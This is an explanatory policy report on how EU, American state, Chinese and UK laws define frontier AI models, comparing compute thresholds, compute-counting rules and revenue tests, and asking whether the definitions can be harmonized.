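# How national laws define frontier AI models, and whether the definitions can be reconciled

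## What the laws try to define and why agreement matters

A frontier AI model is a model at or near the most capable of its time. Familiar examples are the large neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies train them on vast collections of text, code and images, and they can write software, analyze documents and answer questions in almost any field. Since 2023 governments have begun to write rules for such models, in Europe and the United States largely because the strongest ones might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or escape their developer's control. The European Union, three American states, China and the United Kingdom differ on what the rules should cover, and not all of them define it in terms of a model.

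Everyday use of the term "frontier model" can differ from its legal definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised the state's governor, named eight frontier models of the day, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3. A few months later, California passed a law that reserves the term for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put only three models above that threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Of the eight models in the California report, only Grok-3 is among those three. Epoch AI relies on outside estimates and may have missed some models, but R1 is probably below the threshold, since it drew attention for how little its training seemed to cost.

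### What a scope definition does

A statute's "scope" determines whom it binds. If a developer's models fall outside the scope, the developer has no duties under the statute. Laws usually define scope with a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues describe as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets.

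Without a workable test of whether a law applies to them, cautious companies spend money on duties they do not have, while others unknowingly break the rules. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that a vague scope also harms the public by weakening compliance and increasing litigation.

Definitions of frontier AI most often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to improve its outputs. A bigger network or more data requires more operations, and models trained with more operations have tended to be more capable. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, so it knows early whether a law will apply. The next section takes up the harder question of which operations count. However, compute is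 only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, a model can become dangerous while staying under the threshold, and *Legal Considerations* treats this as the main way a compute definition becomes outdated.

Legislators can also use measures other than compute. Bommasani and colleagues group these into properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of building the model; the model's performance on tests; and its impact, such as how many people use it. The American state laws use the developer's revenue alongside a compute threshold, and the EU lets its regulator consider capability and reach.

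### Models, systems, companies and services

A model is only one part of the product people use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it in early 2023.

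Whether a regulator acts on a model or on the system built around it can determine who is held responsible for a harm and whether the remedy works. In a Chinese case over an app called AlienChat, a court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material but did not fault the maker of the underlying model, because it found that components of the system had elicited the output. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The ban and the remedy both applied to the service, so the model may still have contained whatever it had learned from the data.

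The statutes blur this boundary. The EU's AI Act defines an "AI system" and a "general-purpose AI model" but never a plain "AI model", as the European Commission's text of *Article 3* shows. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU defines an AI *system* in nearly the same words. Sun and colleagues trace most such definitions to texts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which made the ambiguity worse when it revised them.

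So far this does little harm at the frontier, because a compute threshold determines which models count, and training compute is measured for the model, not the app around it. It could matter more for agents, products that let a model operate a computer on its own. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) warns that rules written for models will not cover agentic systems such as OpenAI Codex, which bring their own risks.

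The laws also differ in what they attach duties to. The EU starts with the model and places duties on the provider that puts it on the European market. The American states start with the company. They define a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and they place more duties on a large developer than on a small one for an identical model. China starts with services offered to the public.

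If a company trains a very large model and uses it only internally, China's filing procedure does not apply. California's law still does, and a large company must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that internal use. Whether EU law applies depends partly on whether the use counts as research, development or prototyping before the model reaches the market.

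### The two base categories

Both the EU and the American states build their definitions in two layers. A broad base category takes in versatile models of any strength, and a narrower one above it picks out the most powerful. The base categories look like this:

| | General-purpose AI model | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Where | EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | California, New York and Illinois acts |
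| Training | Large amounts of data with self-supervision, as a typical case and not a condition | A broad data set |
| Generality | The model displays significant generality | The developer designed it for general output |
| Tasks | Performs many distinct tasks competently | Adapts to many distinctive tasks |
| Use in other products | Other systems and applications can integrate it | No separate test |
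| Exclusions | Models in research, development or prototyping before market release | None in the definition |
| Category above it | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Frontier model |

(Self-supervision means that the model learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, without people labeling examples.)

Bommasani and colleagues treat the two terms as different names for one thing, which is right for any well-known chatbot model. But the EU's test depends on what a model can do, while the American test depends partly on what its developer meant it to do. A model that was trained on a narrow data set but turned out to be surprisingly versatile could satisfy the EU's definition and fail the American one.

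The exclusion for research models is also narrower than it looks, because providers must notify the European Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can happen well before release.

The laws differ more in what they require of developers of base-category models. The EU already imposes duties on technical documentation and copyright at this level. California imposes none for a foundation model that falls short of the frontier, and only encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving one. Most of the international disagreement, however, is about the upper layer and centers on two numbers.

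### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The higher number comes from President Biden's order on AI of October 30, 2023 (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). The order contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". One covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The other, which applied only until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. This was the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. California legislators borrowed the 10^26 figure for a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but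 the three state laws enacted since then use the same figure.

European negotiators were working on their own rules at about the same time. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts that whether to regulate the makers of foundation models at all was among the most heavily lobbied questions in the talks that led to the political agreement of December 8, 2023. CSIS reports that the American threshold became a benchmark for the negotiators. The act that the EU adopted in June 2024 set a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

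The two figures also have different legal effects. Under the American placeholder, the number alone determined whether a general-purpose model was covered. The EU's upper category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that crosses 10^25 is only presumed to have them, and the Commission can also include a model below that threshold.

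*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) translates the tenfold difference roughly into money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, whereas many companies, including European ones, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

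Sexton, using Epoch AI's data, reports that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute by June 2025, while a handful were thought to have passed the American threshold of 10^26. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its threshold, but it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

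### The regimes as they stand

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, in the EU, providers of the most advanced models have had duties since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Its powers include evaluating a model and requesting its withdrawal. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

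California's law took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's law, which Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 to align with California's, takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but many of its duties begin in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

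China requires providers of public-facing AI services to file them with the authorities before or soon after launch. The United Kingdom has no statutory definition of a frontier AI model, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

The US federal government has moved away from defining frontier models by compute. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

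### What harmonization could mean

Harmonization is the bringing of different countries' rules into line, and people use the word for at least three different results.

Laws can agree by using identical text, and those of California, New York and Illinois largely do. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions of a foundation model and a frontier model word for word, and the engrossed bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats them almost unchanged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. The definitions could still diverge, because New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the act, while California's Department of Technology must review that state's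 definitions every year and recommend changes.

Another result is that differently worded laws cover the same models. California's yearly review tends toward this result because the department must consider thresholds in international standards and align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes.

The loosest form is accepted equivalence, where each government keeps its own rules and treats compliance with another's as good enough. All three states provide for treating compliance with federal incident-reporting rules this way, but none of those provisions mentions foreign law.

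Equivalence only helps with models that both sides cover. The EU presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, but none of the three American states counts it as a frontier model, so its developer may have no state filing that the EU could accept. For a model above 10^26 operations, recognition is at least possible. Disagreement about scope therefore limits what any later recognition deal can achieve, even though the duties have become similar. CSIS compared nine frameworks, from state bills to the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic, and found that all call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation, but that they differ on which models, companies and harms to cover.

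Developers have the most obvious reason to want the laws to agree. The state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which Crowell & Moring takes to mean every major frontier developer in the world. A developer may then have to report the same serious incident within 15 days in California, within 72 hours in New York, and within two to 15 days under the EU's code, depending on the harm. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonization across jurisdictions critical to reducing this burden.

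Regulators have a less obvious stake in agreement. New York's new office may pass incident reports to other government bodies, but it has no right to reports on models outside its scope. Governments considering an international agreement would face the same difficulty earlier, since they cannot promise each other to test or restrict "frontier models" without a shared way to identify them. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and 29 other governments signed at the 2023 British AI summit, did not supply one, and its signatories agreed only that regulation could include classifying risks "where appropriate".

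There is a serious case against making the definitions uniform. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a threshold follow from the law's purpose, and these laws have different purposes. The EU also wants to guard against large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the American state laws leave out, and a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may be capable of either. Adopting California's threshold would therefore exclude models the EU has its own reasons to watch, while California would burden the "smaller companies behind the frontier" that its legislature expressly set out to spare if it adopted the EU's.

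## Training computation: what is counted and where the line falls

A developer checks whether a model crosses a compute threshold by estimating how many operations the training will take, working out which of them the law counts, and comparing the total with 10^25 in the EU or 10^26 in the American states. The estimate is simple arithmetic for many models. Deciding which operations count is harder, because developers now train a model in several stages, use other models to write some of the training data, and sometimes start from a model that another company trained.

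### Estimating the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The total is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind anyone but set out how the Commission will apply the AI Act.

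Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is well over the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so the formula should count only the parameters in that part. If the example model kept its total size and training data but used only an eighth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 4.5 × 10^24 operations, which is under both lines.

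A developer can also calculate training computation from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's worked examples is a small language model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. At half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same speed, 25,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over nine days and 10^26 in about 94.

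The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the Commission's line. California's statute has no margin of error. Both the Commission and California count a low-precision operation the same as a high-precision one, although chips perform low-precision operations faster. A developer that switches to lower precision can do more operations for the same money, and may cross a line sooner.

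The EU expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute use during training and after release. Meeting the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, so the provider can argue that its model should be exempt.

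### The lower line at 10^23

The EU has a second compute figure, which helps determine whether something is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The American states have no equivalent figure.

The Commission chose 10^23 by looking at models with around a billion parameters, the size that the AI Act's preamble mentions. Its eight unnamed examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft guidelines had put the figure at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its original examples, research models from universities and nonprofits, did not represent the models it wanted to cover.

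The figure of 10^23 operations is only an indication, and generality overrides it in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather stays outside the category even if its training took 10^24 operations. An unusually versatile model is included even if its training took fewer than 10^23.

### Which operations count

For the 10^25 presumption, the EU counts compute cumulatively. The European Commission says providers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it lists examples and exclusions that it may change as technology develops. California sets its rule in one sentence of section 22757.11 of its Business and Professions Code, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. It counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller, more specialized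 data set), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
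| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Counts | Counts for a "preceding foundation model" |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The most important difference is in how the laws treat synthetic data. If a developer has a model write 100 solutions to a math problem and trains on the best ten, the EU counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. Under California's law, it is unclear whether any of that compute counts. The statute lists what the total "shall include", which leaves room for other items, but running a finished model to produce data is not obviously part of training a new one.

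Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^26. In California, whether the model is a frontier model depends on whether generating the synthetic data counts, which the statute leaves open. Training reward models raises a similar but smaller doubt. The EU explicitly excludes it, but a Californian regulator could plausibly count it as computing for reinforcement learning.

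### Training in two stages

If a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The finished model is therefore a frontier model in California, although the base model was not.

California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. A developer that planned both stages from the start therefore qualifies on the first day of the first stage. One that decides on the reinforcement learning only after training has begun becomes a frontier developer later.

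The second stage changes little in the EU. The base model was already far above 10^25, and the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider has to update its documentation and risk assessment but does not have to notify the Commission of a new model.

### When another company does the second stage

The answer changes if a different company takes the finished base model and does the reinforcement learning. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission considers that company the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission reasons that a given change needs more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed threshold would be too lenient for modifiers of small models and too strict for modifiers of large ones.

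Here the modifier used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 37.5 percent of the 8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the base model, so the modifier becomes a provider. Because the base model carried systemic risk, the EU presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

With 2.5 × 10^25 operations it would have stayed just under a third and had none of these duties, even though the combined total of 1.05 × 10^26 is above the American threshold.

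If the modifier cannot learn or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a base model with systemic risk. In this example, the substitution would lower the modifier's threshold by a factor of eight. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

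The EU's rules leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25, enough for the presumption. But the second company added only 22 percent, so by the rule of thumb it is not a provider, and the first company's model was below the threshold. It is unclear who would have to notify the Commission, unless the Commission finds that the modification changed the model significantly anyway.

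California has no one-third rule, so the result depends on how two definitions in its statute interact. The definition of a frontier model adds the computation used in the original training run to that used in any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It does not require the same company to have done both. The model in the example, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, is therefore probably a frontier model regardless of which company finished it.

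But the statute places its duties on frontier developers, and whether a company is one depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The first company stopped at 8 × 10^25 and the second used 3 × 10^25, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer, even though the model is a frontier model.

The text also allows the opposite reading. The person's computing power must be enough to meet the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and those specifications include the original run. If the phrase includes the whole counting rule, the original run's 8 × 10^25 operations count toward the second company's total. That would stop companies from avoiding the law by dividing a model's training between them. The risk exists even within a single corporate group, because the statute combines affiliates' revenue when it identifies large developers but doesn't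 say to combine their compute.

If a fine-tuned model inherits the compute of the original, a university that spent 10^20 operations fine-tuning an openly released model trained with 2 × 10^26 would become a frontier developer. That would be hard to reconcile with a law meant to spare smaller organizations. CSIS notes that California's vetoed 2024 bill had a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models, so legislators knew how to cover developers who modify existing models when they wanted to. The literal reading therefore seems better, even though it leaves a gap. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a frontier model, so the same question could come up there.

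### How many models are above each line

Outside estimates differ on how many models exceed each threshold. In May 2026, CSIS listed three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between the two thresholds.

Epoch AI compiled a longer list around mid-2025. It has 33 models at or above 10^25, eight of them without a figure, and another 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out. Only Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the Claude estimate speculative. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American line, while CSIS puts it above.

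Such disagreements are to be expected given how Epoch AI estimates compute. When a developer has disclosed too little, Epoch AI bases its estimate on the model's test scores, using models whose compute it knows for comparison. When it checked this method on known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Across its wider database, Epoch AI considers its most confident estimates accurate to within a factor of three and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30. Even a factor of three would leave GPT-4.5 anywhere between 2.1 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26.

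In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The statement does not cover every model, and one commenter there pointed out that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26 operations.

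This also matters for the projections in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which extrapolated trends in investment, chip prices and the number of models released. It projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by 2027 (range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030 (range 61 to 528). It counts each large training run once, so R1, which DeepSeek built by training its V3 model further, does not add to the total.

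The three models known as of May 2026 are well short of the ten projected for the start of that year. Secrecy may explain some of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet the largest training run it knows of is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. Either the largest runs have stopped growing at the old rate or companies no longer reveal enough for anyone to estimate them. Anthropic's statement suggests that part of the shortfall also comes from developers getting strong models out of less compute than outsiders assumed.

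### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

If developers can do that, a fixed threshold will exempt increasingly capable models. Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched with 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, just above the EU's threshold. McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. He said the 10^26 threshold had already left one incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation.

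More compute does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. A compute threshold relies on a measure that would rank these models in the wrong order, or at least greatly overstate the gap between them.

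Distillation weakens the link further. Suppose a stronger model, using all of its trillion parameters for each token, generates two trillion tokens of private training data. Each token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction, so generating the data takes about 4 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on the data takes another 3.6 × 10^23. The EU total for the smaller model is about 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold, even if the stronger model took 2 × 10^26 to train. If the developer makes the data public, the EU no longer counts the operations used to generate them, and the total falls to 3.6 × 10^23.

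An earlier version of New York's law had a separate category for distilled models, but legislators dropped it from the final text. CSIS thinks they probably realized that a category based on one technique would miss small, powerful models made with other techniques.

A third problem is the compute a model uses after training, when it answers a question. Models that reason at length before answering do better with more of this compute, and neither the EU nor California counts any of it. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving well beyond the amount of compute per task that they were trained with. Until recently, one could assume that the gains ended at about that amount. If Tillman is right, how capable such a model is depends partly on how much its user is willing to pay.

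This last problem would also affect a law that used test results instead of compute. Tillman thinks it makes tests for dangerous capabilities much harder, because testers could see what the model can do only by spending as much per task as the most determined user.

The main argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it fairly well before training starts. At that point, the developer can only forecast the model's capabilities, because testing them fully requires a trained model. Compute is therefore the most practical measure for a regulator that wants to hear about a model while there is still time to influence its training or security. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy, but values it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can calculate fairly easily.

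AI companies can measure their training computation, but they keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would have some downside for the company. The Commission can demand the calculation from a provider, but everyone else must rely on estimates like Epoch AI's, which are too rough to show which side of the threshold a model falls on when it is close.

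AI companies have suggested another measure, pretraining loss. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and developers already use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects algorithmic improvements that help a model predict text better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and coding. A legal threshold based on loss would therefore miss reinforcement learning, a growing part of training that a compute threshold does count.

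Compute still works well as a trigger for early notification, but much less well as the definition of a dangerous or advanced model. The evidence also weakens the case for the American threshold more than the case for the European one. The American states' threshold of 10^26 may miss several of the strongest models of 2026, whereas a frontier model would have to be about ten times more efficient to fall below the European threshold of 10^25. However, the lower threshold also covers many models that are no longer close to the frontier, such as the original GPT-4.

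### Who can move the lines

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or supplement it with other benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research arm published six studies on regulating general-purpose models in October 2025, and that these cover the compute thresholds. The 10^23 figure and the one-third rule exist only in guidelines, so the Commission can rewrite them by itself. The American figures are in statutes, so California's yearly review can only recommend a new one to the legislature, although New York's regulator may have some room to adjust how its law applies. Epoch AI's projections support raising the thresholds over time to keep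 the number of covered models manageable. Since June 2026, Anthropic has instead pressed to lower the American threshold for large developers to 10^25, the EU's figure. IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

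## Revenue and spending tests in American law

Anthropic's proposal would lower the compute threshold only for large developers. It can do this because American laws test a developer's size as well as its model's compute. California, New York and Illinois all measure size by revenue. New York originally measured it by spending on compute, and a bill in the US House of Representatives would bring back a spending test.

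### California's two tiers

Any company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer in California, however small it is. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The statute, which AGORA reproduces in full, divides the duties like this:

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
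|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a report with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer | Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write one, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same duty |
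| Internal use of frontier models | No separate duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, by default every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework either |
| Employees who work on safety incidents | Do not silence or punish them for reporting dangers, and tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |
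| Civil penalty in the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Some descriptions of the law mention only the large tier. A California State Assembly analysis, for instance, said the bill focused on developers that use an extraordinary amount of compute and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A reader could easily conclude that smaller developers are exempt.

The act also covers smaller developers. One that fails to report an incident breaks the law, although the act sets no fine for it. Its employees, however, can ask a court for an order against retaliation, and the court can award them attorney's fees if they win.

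The revenue test counts all revenue, whether or not it comes from AI or from California. In the text on Counsel Stack, an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would therefore be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model, because the chain's revenue would count. An investor with a minority stake and no control is not an affiliate, and the money it invests is not revenue.

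The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until January 1, 2028. Until then, it could release several frontier models without publishing a safety framework.

Few companies can be in the lower tier, because reaching 10^26 operations is expensive. It takes about 56 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, or roughly $112 million at $2 an hour. A developer in the lower tier can afford about $100 million of compute for one model but had less than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most such companies are probably start-ups funded by investors, and their revenue is a poor guide to what they can afford.

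### New York's change of measure

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different measure, spending on compute. Under the 2025 text, a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. A model distilled from a frontier model could also qualify if its compute cost at least $5 million. The law's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) places the $5 million minimum in the test for developers, not in the definition of a distilled model. Under either reading, the law did not cover a company that had only distilled one cheap model, because it had not spent $100 million.

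This makes the distillation clause much narrower than it looks. It could cover the small models that a leading company distilled from its own large ones, but not an outsider who copied much of a leading model's ability for $10 million, the distillation case that worries people most.

The $100 million condition on the model had a different problem, which was that it depended on chip prices. At $2 per chip-hour, a model at the compute threshold cost slightly more than $100 million, so the two conditions covered nearly the same models. At $1.50, the same model would have cost about $84 million and would no longer have counted as a frontier model. As chip prices fell, more models would have dropped out of the law without being any safer.

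Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text in December 2025. In her approval memo, she raised concerns about the bill and made her signature conditional on lawmakers' agreement to amend it in 2026. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, removed the compute-cost condition and the distillation clause, and replaced the spending test for developers with California's $500 million revenue test.

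The amendment reduced duties for some companies and increased them for others. It also gave New York a lower tier, since the earlier text had placed duties only on large developers. A laboratory with no revenue that had spent $150 million on one frontier model had every duty under the 2025 text and now has only the lower tier's duties. The 2025 text did not cover a company with $10 billion in revenue that trained a frontier model for $60 million, but that company is now a large frontier developer.

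The amendments that changed the definitions also softened other provisions. Cooley reports that they removed a requirement for a yearly independent audit and a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. This fits a pattern CSIS found across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

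New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a statement about its ownership and pay a fee toward the regulator's costs. The regulator must publish a list of the companies that file, so outsiders can see which developers consider themselves large. New York also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, and the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. California has no such exemption. A university with a large hospital can take in well over $500 million a year, so California would treat it as a large developer if it trained a frontier model.

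### The same line in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California but imposes more duties on companies that exceed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), large developers must undergo independent audits, which neither California nor the amended New York law requires. They must also keep a filing on their ownership up to date. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations, as in New York.

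### Federal proposals

The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 has no size test. It would require any developer whose systems cross a compute threshold to submit them for government testing, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. The two House texts of 2026 follow the states more closely and sort developers by size.

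Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft kept the $500 million tier and would have required developers in it to hire a licensed independent organization to audit them. A company would have counted as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue would have had none of the frontier duties, even if it had trained a model using well over 10^26 operations.

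Some people who wanted more regulation criticized the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state laws.

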